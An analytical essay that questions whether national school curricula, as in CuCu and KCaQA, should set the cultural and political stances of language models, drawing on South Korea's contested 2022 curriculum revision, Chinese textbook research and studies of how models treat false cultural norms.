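Opinion surveys are the obvious choice if a society's stance is what its people think. They also represent disagreement better than any of the alternatives, because they show how many people hold each view. Researchers already use them widely. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a test covering ten cultures. Its questions about values come from the World Values Survey, which interviews people in many countries about every five years. Values were the hardest part of the test for the reward models.

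Surveys seldom record why people hold their views, and a list of percentages is little help to someone who wants the colonial period explained. Surveys also can't show that the majority is right. Johnson presents comparing models with survey data as a way to describe what people value, and asks how developers can avoid building today's dominant norms into models in ways that hold back later moral change. A model based on either a survey or a curriculum could have this problem. The curriculum may be the worse basis, because it is revised slowly and doesn't describe any actual generation of adults. South Korean schools began introducing the 2022 curriculum in 2024 and will finish in 2027, so nobody has yet gone through all of it, and a forty-year-old studied under much older ones.

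Online communities describe customs that ministries rarely write down, such as what to bring to a dinner or how to refuse a drink. The best-known collection of these descriptions is CultureBank, built from TikTok and Reddit in 2024. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,885 situations from CultureBank and counted an answer as better when it matched the norms in the community's descriptions.

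The people who happened to post don't seem to have that kind of authority, and many of them are describing somebody else's culture. Yoo and colleagues suspect this is why CultureBank did badly in their experiment. Training on its Korean material raised the model's CLIcK score by 0.024 but lowered its KorNAT score by the same amount. The drop could be due to chance, since there was only one training run. Still, a curriculum looks like the better source for civic matters, while the posts may well be more useful for table manners.

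In *NORMCRAFT*, one model writes a short list of the relevant norms, and another uses the list to answer. This approach would suit any of these sources. A developer could show the list to users, who could see which norm shaped an answer and object to it. If the developer instead fine-tuned the norms into a model, nobody could read them this way.

Law has a much better claim to authority over adults, because it already binds them and they can challenge it through courts and legislatures. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes using legal rules, principles and methods to specify how AI systems should behave, as a complement to other approaches. Combining law with other approaches is sensible, since law mostly settles what people may do and leaves them to decide what to think. South Korea's criminal law provides for the death penalty, for example, but doesn't require anyone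 to approve of it. Statutes also have to be interpreted, and *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that researchers have barely studied how AI systems can interpret rules in ordinary language consistently. Learning outcomes and company principles present the same difficulty, but law at least has courts to resolve it.

*Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss language model, describes a separate training process for controversial topics. The developers wrote a Swiss AI Charter of eleven articles based on constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building, federalism, multilingualism and respect for cultural diversity. A language model uses the charter to judge answers. Most of these values concern how to handle disagreement, so the charter could guide an answer about immigration without requiring it to take a side.

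The developers also surveyed Swiss residents, showing them a principle and asking how far AI chatbots should follow it when talking to users. This comes much closer to measuring what adults want a model to tell them than an ordinary opinion survey, which records what people think about a topic, or a curriculum, which sets out what a state wants children to learn about it. The Swiss survey therefore avoids most of the gap between schooling and adult life. The developers took the results as evidence that the charter captures shared Swiss values. But people agree on principles more easily than on how to apply them. For example, one article calls for responses that support people's independence in making decisions, and few people would object to that until it made the chatbot less helpful to them.

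One possible authority above any single state is UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. *AlignCultura* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2026) presents a dataset of 1,500 questions and answers built around UNESCO's Framework for Cultural Statistics, which sorts culture into nine domains and 46 subdomains, from museums and festivals to video games. These categories help a developer notice gaps, but they were designed for statisticians and contain no stance on anything. One sample question is whether families should serve alcohol at all their gatherings. The preferred answer is that practices vary, and that a respectful host considers people's culture, religion and preferences. This is good advice, but it doesn't come from the framework. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the dataset's answers under instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest, and a Llama model checked them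 against those criteria. UNESCO does publish documents with moral content, such as its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, but they have to be general enough for nearly every government to accept.

Citizens' assemblies fit Gutmann's account best, because their members give one another reasons before they decide. *Living constitutions* (2026), using Denmark as its example, proposes that citizens help write the principles for a national model and revise them as the society's values change. The paper argues that without such principles a country is left with the values of the big AI companies. Critics worry that the public would write bad principles, and the paper responds with tests of how robust its process is.

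In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about a thousand Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that the model trained on the public's principles did as well as the company's own version or better. But it also describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". A minority that loses every vote in parliament could lose in the assembly as well. An assembly is also too small and too slow to rule on hundreds of topics, and voters can't remove its members if they dislike the result.

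Company principles have the weakest claim to represent a society's values. Gutmann says a democracy should reject claims to control education from "self-appointed vanguards who shield themselves from public accountability". An unelected company that kept its rules secret would fit that description fairly well. Publishing the rules helps. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that written principles such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude are easier for the public to understand and debate than the hidden choices of the workers who rate a model's answers. A company can also correct a bad principle within days, whereas a ministry may need years. But the public can only criticise the company's principles, and the company can ignore the criticism.

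The third premise is therefore false as it stands. If a society's stance is what its people think, a good survey is better evidence of it than a curriculum, and if it is what the society's institutions have decided for everyone, the law is a better source. The curriculum does cover more, especially in history and public institutions, where it gives a connected list of topics that no survey or statute provides. This makes it an excellent starting point for a developer deciding what a Korean assistant should be able to discuss, but it doesn't settle what the assistant should conclude about those topics.

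A developer could combine sources. For the death penalty, a model could take the legal position from the statute and public opinion from surveys, and follow the curriculum in treating the question as open to argument. Someone would still have to decide which source to use for which question, and that is the kind of judgement Yoo and colleagues hoped to avoid. A developer could at least consult the people who will use the model on that decision, as the Swiss team did on its charter.

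## Who decides what a curriculum says

In *From National Curricula to Cultural Awareness*, Yoo and colleagues say that experts and the public drove the curriculum revision behind their Korean dataset, and that the result reflects an institutional consensus. The Korean press covered the revision closely in 2022, so readers can check who wrote the disputed parts and who agreed to them.

### The 2022 revision in South Korea

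South Korea's Ministry of Education commissions teams of academics and teachers to draft the curriculum for each subject. The history team began work under the progressive president Moon Jae-in, but its draft appeared on 30 August 2022, a few months after the conservative Yoon Suk Yeol took office. Two passages drew most of the criticism. The 2015 curriculum had said the Korean War started with a full-scale invasion by North Korea, while the draft mentioned only "the Korean War and the entrenchment of the North-South division". The draft also described the country's political development since 1945 as the growth of "democracy", but conservatives wanted "liberal democracy". On 31 August, the ministry announced that it would have the draft revised, according to Han's *Received 7,860 Public Opinions on Revised Curriculum*.

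The 7,860 comments arrived through a public website by 13 September. Members of the general public, including parents, sent 4,751 of them, teachers sent 2,648 and students 461. Social studies drew 1,361, ethics 1,078 and history 715. The ministry passed the comments to the drafting teams and made a "special request" to the history team for a more balanced text. It acknowledged that many comments called the draft biased and others defended it. The comments can't show how many Koreans held each view, because only people who cared enough to write took part, and any organisation could ask its members to write.

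Before the public hearings, the history team restored the mention of the North Korean invasion but would not change the word "democracy". Restoring the mention is a good example of outsiders improving a text that experts wrote, since nobody seriously doubts that North Korea invaded on 25 June 1950.

The hearings ran from 28 September to 8 October. The Center for Historical Truth and Justice, a progressive research institute, published a statement accusing organised groups of throwing almost all of them into chaos. The statement lists the groups' main demands on history as "liberal democracy", the invasion, and less modern history and more on earlier periods. The institute is a party to the dispute, but Han also reports in *'Freedom Democracy' Included in 2022 Revised Curriculum... Gender Equality Removed (Comprehensive)* that fierce opposition from conservative groups disrupted the hearings.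 Han reports in *'2022 Revised Curriculum' General Public Hearing* that at the last hearing, on the curriculum's general framework, the ministry left out goals for ecological and labour education and promised "value-neutral" wording instead.

The history team still kept its wording, so the ministry changed it. The version it published on 9 November used "liberal democracy", which the ministry had added through a steering committee chaired by its own vice minister, Jang Sang-yoon. An official told Han that the ministry had stepped in because the team had not reflected the public's concerns. The new primary social studies text also mentioned "freedom of enterprise", and the middle school text mentioned a market economy "based on free competition".

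The ministry made a second set of changes to passages on gender and sexuality. A high school social studies course had listed people with disabilities, migrants and sexual minorities as examples of social minorities. The new version referred instead to people who face discrimination because of "gender, age, race, nationality, disability, etc." In ethics, "the meaning of gender equality" became "the ethical problem of gender discrimination". Some commenters had asked for "equality of the two sexes" instead, because they thought the Korean word for gender equality implied more than two genders.

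Church groups were prominent in this campaign, and the changes didn't satisfy all of them. On 25 November, church and civic groups in South Gyeongsang province rallied to have the whole draft scrapped, as Lee reported for The Asia Business Daily. State bodies also disagreed with each other, as they did over the death penalty. On 28 November, Song Doo-hwan, then chair of the National Human Rights Commission, called the removal of "sexual minorities" a retreat that could deepen discrimination. The ministry replied that "controversial terms" need public consensus before schools teach them, according to the Korea Herald's *Dispute continues over removal of 'sexual minority' from curriculum*.

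On 5 December some members of the steering committee proposed ten amendments to the ministry's text and asked for a vote. Jang refused to hold one. Two teachers' organisations then reported him to the police for abuse of authority and dereliction of duty, according to Han in *Teacher Organization Files Complaint Against Deputy Education Minister Jang Sang-yoon*.

Another 1,574 comments had come in during November, mostly about gender and liberal democracy. The ministry kept "liberal democracy" alongside "democracy" and "liberal democratic basic order" but accepted a request from historians' societies for more pre-modern history, Han reports in *2022 Revised Curriculum Proposes Increasing the Proportion of 'Pre-Modern History'*. The new National Education Commission approved the curriculum on 14 December, and the ministry issued it on 22 December.

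### The reasons on each side

Conservatives argue that a history course should use the same language as the constitution, which refers to a "liberal democratic basic order". They add that North Korea also calls itself democratic, so pupils need a term that distinguishes the two systems. The ministry also made the constitutional argument, and concluded that the public had already agreed on the term.

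South Korean progressives think plain "democracy" is more neutral. The country's dictators used "liberal democracy" to mean little more than opposition to communism and the North, and the constitution's phrase dates from 1972, when Park Chung-hee rewrote the constitution to extend his own rule. A pupil could reasonably conclude from the ministry's wording that the state was a liberal democracy from its foundation in 1948, although its first president rigged elections and jailed opponents. Defenders of the wording can answer that the phrase survived in the democratic constitution of 1987, which voters approved in a referendum. That is a strong reply, although voting for a constitution doesn't commit anyone to a particular account of 1948.

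The ministry said that naming sexual minorities might confuse adolescents who were still forming their identity, and that society was divided over whether to recognise a third gender. The main teachers' union answered that the new wording was a way to avoid two words, and human rights campaigners said that it made a group of people invisible. In a 2018 survey of 4,065 middle school students, 78 per cent thought schools should teach about sexual minorities, but only 21 per cent had received any information about them at school. About three in ten had already wondered about their own sexual orientation, which weakens the argument about confusion but doesn't settle what parents are entitled to ask of a school.

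The ministry applied different standards to the two disputes. It kept "liberal democracy" despite much opposition because the term appears in law. It removed "sexual minorities" because of opposition, although the law that set up the Human Rights Commission lists sexual orientation among the forbidden grounds of discrimination. The ministry could have kept both terms on legal grounds or removed both because they were contested.

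### Expertise and consensus

Most of the curriculum does reflect expertise. Specialists drafted it, and nobody fought over the outcomes on climate or maps. But the ministry published different wording on "liberal democracy" from what the experts had written. A developer who trains a model on the published wording can't cite the historians' authority for it, because they had refused to write it. A model's stance most needs justification on disputed passages like this one.

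The claim of consensus is weaker still. One study that Yoo and colleagues cite for it, *Analysis of the issues that emerged in the revision* (2023), examines comments on the YouTube hearing for social studies and identifies three disputes, all about how to divide and list the subjects, such as whether middle schools should separate geography from social science. The study is decent evidence that the public took part, but it documents disagreement. Even the conservative Korea Christian Council complained that the revision lacked a national consensus, according to Seomideum's *Korean Churches Federation Urgent Statement*.

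The longer history makes it hard to believe that there is a settled view. A conservative government wrote "liberal democracy" into the history curriculum in 2011, a progressive one changed it back to "democracy" in 2018, and another conservative one restored "liberal democracy" in 2022. A model trained on each version in turn would have changed its vocabulary with the government, even though it was describing the same events.

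A defender of the method could answer that this is how democratic control of education should work. Voters elected Yoon, his ministry overruled unelected academics, and later voters could elect someone who would undo the change. Gutmann, who denies that being right gives experts authority over schools, would have some sympathy with this. The ministry also published its drafts and let anyone comment, which is more than most companies do before they retrain a model. The defence works for schools, but it treats the curriculum as a statement of the current government's view rather than society's. It is also hard to reconcile with Jang's refusal to hold a vote.

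Political bargaining affects what a curriculum emphasises as well as its wording. In December 2022, the ministry made a late concession to the historians' societies, raising the number of pre-modern outcomes in high school Korean history from six to nine. KCaQA contains 216 question-and-answer pairs for each outcome that passes its filter. If all three new outcomes passed, the concession added to the dataset 648 pairs about ancient and medieval Korea and the Joseon dynasty, without anyone working on language models deciding that Koreans care more about those periods.

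### After the change of government

Yoon lost office in April 2025 over his attempt to impose martial law, and the progressive Lee Jae Myung won the election that followed. The 2022 curriculum is still in force, but the new government has begun to change it. 김 (2026) reports in *"배재고 사태 막아야"…중학교 근현대사 20→30% 확대 추진* ("Middle school modern history to rise from 20 to 30 per cent") that the National Education Commission voted in July 2026, by 13 to 4 with 2 abstentions, to start raising the share of modern history in middle school history from 20 to 30 per cent. The change would take effect in 2030.

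Supporters noted that two weeks earlier, members of a high school baseball team had chanted slogans mocking the pro-democracy uprising of May 1980. They argued that pupils who knew more modern history would be less likely to chant such slogans. In 2022, conservatives had complained that schools taught too much modern history. The Education Ministry also asked for more time for history and a new high school course on analysing historical content, but 김 mentions no plan to restore either "democracy" or "sexual minorities".

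The constitutional text behind the ministry's argument may change too. In October 2026 President Lee renewed his call to add the country's pro-democracy movements to the preamble (Jung, 2026, *Lee pushes to enshrine pro-democracy movements in Constitution*). If he succeeds, a later ministry could cite the amended preamble to support a rather different history course.

The National Education Commission was meant to protect long-term policy from such swings. 송 (2026) reports in *국교위 '진영 대표' 구조 손봐야…3기 구성 개편 필요* ("The commission's structure of rival camps needs fixing") that critics see it as another place for the parties to fight, because parties and interest groups each nominate members to speak for them. The article is part of a series produced with a large teachers' federation, which has its own interest in who sits on the commission. Still, in July 2026 the commission took a step that could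 appeal to both camps, adopting a principle that protects teachers who present social controversies from several perspectives. Critics told the news agency Newspim that the protection was vague and that the duty of neutrality could make teachers timid. A model that followed this principle would explain the argument over "liberal democracy" instead of adopting either side's term.

Conservatives now make the complaint that progressives made in 2022, when the ministry overruled historians. Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul, is developing its own modern history textbook under its superintendent of education, Ahn Min-seok. In October 2026 his office went ahead with a lecture by Hwang Hyun-pil, a history lecturer whose past remarks on the Korean War had drawn accusations of bias. 이지혜 (Lee Ji-hye), a conservative member of the provincial council, conceded that the lecture didn't prove Hwang had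 improperly influenced the textbook, but asked who would decide its contents and who would check them. Lee also said that history lessons should not serve a superintendent's beliefs.

### What a new textbook did in China

Unlike South Koreans, Chinese citizens cannot vote out the government that edits their curriculum. China's government introduced new high school politics textbooks between 2004 and 2010 with the declared aim of shaping pupils' beliefs. The head of the committee that rewrote them called the work "an act at the state level" rather than the academic work of individual authors. New passages taught that political participation is orderly only under the leadership of the Communist Party, and that markets left to themselves cause waste and instability.

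Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, found a way to measure what the books did. Provinces switched in different years, and each switch applied only to pupils who were just starting high school. Two students from the same province, one year apart, could therefore have studied entirely different books. In 2013 the researchers surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University and estimated this relationship:

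attitude = year effect + province effect + β × new textbook + other differences

The year effect covers anything that made all students who started school in a given year think differently, and the province effect covers lasting differences between provinces such as Beijing and Yunnan. "New textbook" is 1 for students who used the new books and 0 for the others, so β is the change the books caused, provided nothing else changed for the same students at the same time.

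The new books often moved students' views towards the government's. Students who had used them trusted officials more, saw China as more democratic, and were more sceptical of free markets. The shifts were modest, at around 10 to 20 per cent of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely students' answers varied. The researchers also calculated persuasion rates: of the students who would not otherwise have held the government's preferred view, the share who did after using the new books. The median rate was 8 per cent, at the top of the range earlier research had found for Fox News in the United States.

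Some aims failed. The books had no clear effect on national identity or on attitudes to ethnic minorities, and support for environmental protection moved slightly in the wrong direction.

The students' answers covered the whole scale, which suggests they hadn't merely learned what to say. Nor did their trust in banks, foreign investors and other bodies outside government rise, as it might have if the new books had simply made them more agreeable. Only 18.6 per cent of undergraduates replied to the survey, but when the researchers later persuaded 347 of those who hadn't replied to fill in a paper version, the results pointed the same way on eight of twelve groups of questions. Peking University's students are far from typical, so the effect on other young people could be larger or smaller.

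These findings make it harder to defend a curriculum by showing that the public agrees with it, since some people may agree because the government taught them to. A Chinese model trained on the new textbooks might match young graduates' opinions on democracy slightly better than one trained on the old books, but that would be poor evidence that the graduates had chosen the official view. The effects are small, so most of what students think still comes from elsewhere.

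### Political control of schooling

China's textbooks also have expert authors and official approval, so a developer who wants to use South Korea's curriculum but not China's needs some other way to distinguish them. *Varieties of Indoctrination*, by Neundorf, Nazrullaeva and colleagues, provides the most complete comparison. It defines indoctrination as a regime's deliberate effort to raise citizens who support its principles, whether democratic or authoritarian, so a lesson in favour of free elections would count. For the dataset, 760 experts rated 160 countries for the period 1945 to 2021.

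The dataset measures a government's capacity to indoctrinate separately from what it teaches. Capacity depends on how far the state controls the curriculum, textbooks and teachers, and on how much effort schools put into political education. On a scale from 0 to 1, North Korea scored 0.932 in 2021 and China 0.866. The United Arab Emirates was also among the five highest. Norway scored 0.566, which is above the world average, although parliament, teachers and the public all have a say in its curriculum. Central control by itself is a poor test of whether a curriculum deserves deference.

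Content separates them much better. The score for democratic content rises when schools teach political rights, present several views of history, and let pupils discuss what they learn. North Korea scored 0.031 and China 0.295. Democracies generally score higher, but a country's political system doesn't fully predict its score. Benin ranked 95th in the world for liberal democracy in 2021 but 22nd for democratic content in schools, ahead of Japan.

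Experts may rate a country's classrooms by what they already think of its government. The median country had five raters, but some had only one, and the ratings end in 2021. They are more useful for identifying large differences, like that between North Korea and Norway, than for deciding whether one democracy's curriculum is slightly more open than another's.

Russia shows how much one country's curriculum can change. Soviet schools scored high on control and low on democratic content until the late 1980s, when reforms under Mikhail Gorbachev let teachers admit that the Communist Party had made mistakes. Vladimir Putin reversed the trend. In 2003 he said that history textbooks should not "become a platform for a new political and ideological struggle", which sounds much like what South Korean politicians say about neutrality. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, pressure on teachers grew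 and classroom discussion shrank. In 2023 the state gave older pupils a single history textbook, co-written by Putin's aide Vladimir Medinsky, that justifies the invasion of Ukraine. A Russian developer who applied CuCu to the official history programme could produce a model that gave adults the same justification. The developer could also truthfully say that experts had written the source and the state had approved it.

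### Deferring to every government or choosing between them

If developers defer to any official curriculum, they have to treat Norway's and North Korea's alike. To accept some and reject others, they need a standard for choosing, and that standard can't come from a curriculum. Yoo and colleagues advise developers to examine a curriculum carefully before adopting it, but they don't say what should disqualify one.

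Treating all governments alike favors governments over their critics. If a company trains a model on Russia's official account of the war, the people who lose most are Russians who reject that account and can't safely say so. Some people would still accept equal treatment. They might argue that an American or Korean company has no right to grade other countries' schools, and that powerful states have often called their own values universal. This is a fair warning about arrogance. But a state's right to be free from foreign interference is a right against other states, and it doesn't imply that the state may decide what its citizens hear from a machine.

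A more attractive answer is to defer only to democracies. Official approval matters because citizens can criticise the decision and replace the people who made it. Where they can't, approval has much less weight. This would exclude China and Russia for a principled reason. It would also leave a very large share of the world's people without a source, although a developer could give them reports of what various groups think. The developer would also be judging a whole country when the problem may be in one passage. South Korea was a democracy in 2022, but its vice minister refused a vote on the disputed wording.

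Judging each learning outcome separately seems better, and Gutmann's principle of nonrepression could serve as the test. The Chinese passage on orderly participation would fail, but advice from the same textbooks to avoid wasteful consumption would pass. South Korea's open-ended outcome on the death penalty would also pass. An outcome that required pupils to defend one side of a territorial dispute would be much more doubtful.

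A developer that tests curricula in this way relies on a liberal principle that many governments reject. It should admit this, and it can no longer claim to have avoided taking a position. The curriculum could still have a role, despite the objection that the developer might as well apply the principle directly. The test could exclude some stances and leave each country to choose among the rest, much as a constitutional court strikes down some laws but leaves the legislature free to make many others. Where to set the limits, and whether companies may set them as fixed red lines, remain open questions.

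The remaining option is to have the model report what a curriculum says instead of asserting it as true. A developer could then use every curriculum in the world as evidence of what governments teach, as long as the model's answers name the source.

### When a model turns a claim into a custom

Current models are bad at keeping that kind of distance. In *The Culture Within*, researchers gave three models false norms, such as that Indonesians open a gift as soon as they receive it. Between 93 and 98 per cent of the answers presented the advice as the custom of the named country. Of the answers that did not match the documented norm, at most 14 per cent expressed any doubt.

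Models that followed the false norm could often still produce the right answer. When the researchers blocked the norm inside the Llama and Gemma models, the models returned to the right answer in more than 85 per cent of the cases they had answered correctly from the country's name alone. Whether a model followed the norm depended mostly on how the prompt presented it. The table shows the percentage of answers that still matched the documented custom.

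| How the prompt presented the false norm | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As coming from a guide to local customs | 6.5 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| As a plain statement | 18.0 | 15.2 | 48.0 |
| As hearsay | 30.5 | 45.0 | 86.0 |
| As a statement that the user then doubts | 43.2 | 59.5 | 91.0 |

An authoritative source made all three models less critical. An official curriculum looks about as authoritative as a source can, so a model given one could easily present a ministry's wording as what the country's people believe. The study does not test this directly. It covers manners more than politics, uses only English prompts, and tests small models with up to 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

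Training can raise or lower a model's resistance to false norms. Fine-tuning on correct answers about each country improved the models' knowledge, but they then resisted false norms even less often, in only 4 to 15 per cent of cases for countries that had appeared in the training. Adding examples that corrected false norms raised resistance to between 85 and 92 per cent, but the models then followed true norms somewhat less often than before any training. A model trained this way may wrongly correct someone who describes a real custom of her own community. A dataset like KCaQA, which trains a model to answer in line with one official source, looks more like the training that lowered resistance, but only an experiment on political claims could confirm that it has the same effect.

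### A ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates

Governments can ask for an official stance without a curriculum. Albergotti (2026) reports in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that in February 2026 OpenAI was working with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, on a version of ChatGPT fine-tuned for the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI officials confirmed that the Emirati government would use it. The model would be fluent in the local dialect of Arabic and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the Emirates hoped it would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's. That claim rests on a single unnamed source, and the details were still under discussion.

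G42's chairman is the president's brother and the country's national security adviser, so the customer, the supplier and the authority whose positions the model might follow would all be close to one family. The global version of ChatGPT would remain available in the country, which makes the plan easier to defend than replacing everyone's assistant with an official one. A ministry may reasonably want an assistant that drafts letters in line with its policies, much as it expects its press officers to follow them.

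The case would be different if the same model answered the public's questions about the monarchy. A developer that defers to official sources on principle would have little ground for objecting to the monarchy's account, which is as official as any learning outcome set in Seoul. OpenAI could object because its published limits on localisation forbid changing the substance or balance of the facts. If it applies those limits to the Emirates, it will be judging a government's request by its own standard, not one set by a government.

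## What curricula leave out

South Koreans could argue about "liberal democracy" in 2022 because they could read the words in the draft curriculum. Omissions are harder to notice, but they also affect a model trained on the text. Every document leaves things out, so an omission isn't necessarily a fault. Two older ideas, one from education and one from cultural theory, help explain when an omission matters.

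### The null curriculum and the selective tradition

Elliot Eisner, an American specialist in art education, distinguished three kinds of curriculum in *The Educational Imagination* (1979). The explicit curriculum is what a school sets out to teach. The implicit curriculum is what pupils pick up that isn't written down, such as ideas about how girls ought to behave. The null curriculum is what pupils get no chance to learn. Eisner argued, in a thesis Lebeaume quotes in *Curriculum exclu, implicite, explicite*, that ignorance has effects of its own because it limits the options people can consider and the angles from which they can see a problem. Schools teach about wars, for example, but not about peace. Pupils may also draw conclusions from what schools leave out. ASCD's *Reimagining the Null Curriculum* (2017) suggests that pupils who never learn to question sexist language in books learn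 that questioning it isn't essential.

Schools leave out nearly everything, and many omissions, such as beekeeping, are uncontroversial. A critic of an omission therefore has to argue that the missing material was worth teaching, and people disagree about that as much as they disagree about the curriculum itself.

Eisner explains what an omission does to the learner, while the Welsh critic Raymond Williams was more interested in the pattern of omissions, which he thought tended to favour the dominant culture. In *Base and Superstructure in Marxist Cultural Theory*, he describes a "selective tradition", in which the dominant culture emphasises some meanings and practices from a society's past and present, neglects others, and passes off the result as "the significant past". It may also keep something in a diluted form that no longer contradicts the rest. Williams thought schools were usually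 the main channel for this.

Williams was a Marxist and explained the selection by class rule, but the idea is useful without that explanation. He also argued that political opponents can disagree sincerely and still stay within limits set by the dominant culture. Newspapers are therefore an incomplete guide to a curriculum's gaps, because they report what one party wants to include and another wants to remove, but rarely what neither thought of.

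### Why things are missing

Curricula leave out some material because students are children. Human Rights Watch's *South Korea Backslides on Sex Education* reported that the country's new sex education curriculum in 2017 did not mention homosexuality. The education ministry later cited the risk of confusing adolescents when it removed "sexual minorities" from another subject. That reason may hold for a twelve-year-old, but it doesn't apply to men in their twenties, among whom Human Rights Watch reported that HIV infections were rising fastest. An official said in 2017 that the omission did not necessarily mean teachers should avoid the topic, and a teacher can fill such a gap using her own judgement.

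Political compromise also removes content from curricula. In 2022, the ministry dropped the goals for ecological and labour education, apparently to calm the dispute.

Delay between revisions is a simpler cause. The ministry issued the current curriculum in December 2022, so it can't mention President Yoon's attempt to impose martial law two years later, although few events matter more in Korean politics today. Publishers can partly make up for such delays. According to Jiji Press' *ほぼ全てにQRコード掲載 加速するデジタル対応* (2024), some of the Japanese middle school textbooks that passed review in March 2024 cover Russia's invasion of Ukraine, although the guidelines they follow predate the war. Some also mention the shooting of former prime minister Shinzo Abe, but none covers the Unification Church controversy that followed.

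Finally, institutions never write down most of everyday life. Guests at a Korean wedding bring cash in an envelope, and the right amount depends on how well they know the couple, but people learn this without a ministry making it a learning outcome. *On Raymond Williams* attributes to Williams the view that documents never record all of a culture's practices and values. Yoo and colleagues similarly concede in *From National Curricula to Cultural Awareness* that curricula represent institutionalised knowledge, not the full range of cultural expression.

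Shortening is the remaining cause, and it led to the best-known omission from the 2022 curriculum.

### The May 18 uprising

In May 1980, people in the south-western city of Gwangju rose up against the military officers who had seized power, and soldiers killed well over a hundred of them. Many South Koreans regard the uprising, which they call the May 18 movement, as a foundation of their democracy. The 2022 curriculum does not name it, as Park reported in *Controversy Over Omission of '5·18 Minju Movement'* about two weeks after the ministry issued the text.

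The ministry said the reference to the May 18 uprising disappeared when the curriculum was simplified. Nam and Kim (2023) report in *Education Ministry Was Quick to Add the Missing “Invasion of the South”* that the revision was meant to give textbook writers more freedom. It shortened the learning outcomes in every subject and removed the lists of "learning elements" that used to accompany them. An official added that the researchers, not the government, had left the uprising out. Their panel dated from December 2021, before Yoon took office, and its first draft did not mention the uprising either. Chung reports in *Ministry denies omission of Gwangju from history books was political* that the wider reform also cut class hours over three years of high school from 2,890 to 2,720. The curriculum also omitted the Jeju uprising of 1948–49, in which as many as 30,000 people died.

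On 4 January 2023, organisations that commemorate the May 18 uprising met in Gwangju and demanded that the government withdraw the curriculum. The same day, 58 opposition members of parliament condemned its omission of the uprising. One of them, Seo Young-seok, pointed out that the curriculum still included the revolution of April 1960 and the uprising of June 1987, according to Oh in *'5·18' Removed from New Curriculum... Opposition Party Condemns as "Democracy Backslide"*. Another accused Yoon's government of cutting May 18 to suit its tastes, although Yoon had called it the cornerstone of national unity the year before.

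The dates support the ministry's account of who first left the uprising out, but they don't explain why it stayed out. Simplification had also removed North Korea's invasion from the August 2022 draft, and the ministry promptly asked the researchers to restore it. The ministry later overruled them on "liberal democracy". It could have restored the May 18 uprising too, but did nothing until people protested. Even if nobody intended to slight Gwangju, whoever shortened the text had to choose what to keep, and they kept two of the three uprisings.

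Because the curriculum was already official, the education minister, Lee Ju-ho, promised to put May 18 into the editing standards, which textbooks must meet to win approval. Yoo Byung-don's *Ministry of Education Announces Implementation of Textbook Review* reports that the standards made a special provision for history. In August 2024, a state institute approved history books from seven middle school and nine high school publishers, for use from 2025 (The Korea Times, 2024). 임's *2022 교육과정 한국사 교과서2의 현대사(2단원) 서술의 분석과 비판*, an analysis of how the new textbooks treat modern history, compares the nine high school books' accounts of May 18 and the other two uprisings, so the movement did return to the classroom. Asia Economy's *Lee Seungman Described as 'Long-term Ruler'... New History Textbook Released* reports concerns that some of the new books lean conservative.

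All of this repair took place in documents that CuCu doesn't use, and none of the learning outcomes mentions May 18. Some of KCaQA's answers may still mention the uprising, because a model could easily bring it up when answering a question about Korean democracy. But then a Chinese or American model determines whether the uprising appears and how it is described.

### What silence does to a model

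The reason for an omission makes no difference to the training itself. Fine-tuning adjusts a model to reduce its average error on the example answers, which developers usually measure like this:

error = −[log p(a₁ | q₁) + log p(a₂ | q₂) + … + log p(a_N | q_N)] / N

Here qᵢ is a question, aᵢ is its example answer, and p(aᵢ | qᵢ) is the probability the model gives to that answer. A topic without examples adds nothing to the sum, whether a censor removed it or an editor had no room for it.

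The reason for a gap suggests what the developer should do about it. If the ministry left something out for the sake of children, a model for adults should probably include it. The editing standards could fill a gap left by shortening, more recent laws and news could fill one caused by delay, and surveys or online posts could help with wedding envelopes. Gaps left by political compromise are the hardest to fill, because doing so means entering a dispute that the ministry chose to avoid.

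Eisner's account of ignorance doesn't fit a language model very well. A pupil who never hears about Gwangju at school may not know that anything happened there, but a model's earlier training almost certainly included text about it. The model lacks an example based on the curriculum, so it relies on that earlier training.

A model trained on KCaQA may still sound Korean, because the dataset's examples teach it to write that way. Suppose a man asks such a model, in Korean, whether he should take in his widowed mother or find her a care home. Korean schools teach family duties in Moral Education, a subject that Yoo and colleagues did not use. The model might reply in polite Korean, mention the country's ageing population, and then advise him to put his own well-being first. Jeripity Venkata found this kind of individualist advice in leading models, and the man would be unable to tell that it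 did not come from the Korean curriculum.

Training on some topics can also change a model's answers on others, as it did in the experiment by Dierking and colleagues. Fine-tuning a model on Korean history and law might therefore also change its answers about family duties, in a direction nobody chose or approved.

Gaps can also appear when models write the answers. Yoo and colleagues found that some of KCaQA's non-Korean answers omit details of major events such as the March First Movement, the mass protests of 1919 against Japanese rule. They suspect that the answer's language influences what the model includes.

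Silence is different from both denial and neutrality, as the example of May 18 shows.

| Treatment of May 18 | What the training examples contain | What the model would probably say |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Denial | Claims that it was a riot or a North Korean plot | The same claims |
| Neutrality | Competing interpretations, without a verdict | A summary of the interpretations |
| Silence | Nothing | Roughly what it would have said before, perhaps in a more Korean voice |

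Denials do the most harm, but omissions are harder to criticize because they contain no false sentence to quote. Developers can also easily mistake an omission for neutrality, since a dataset with no examples about family duties contains no position on them. But the answers of a model trained on it will still reflect a position when users ask about those duties.

A developer could test for this by asking a model the same questions before and after fine-tuning, some on topics the dataset covers and some on topics it omits. Reviewers would rate how Korean each answer sounds separately from the stance it takes. If answers on the omitted topics sound more Korean but take the same stance as before, that stance comes from the model's earlier training. If the stance also changes, training on the covered topics has probably affected it. For a stricter test, the developer could remove every example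 about one covered topic, such as the separation of powers, train a second copy of the model on the rest, and compare the two copies.

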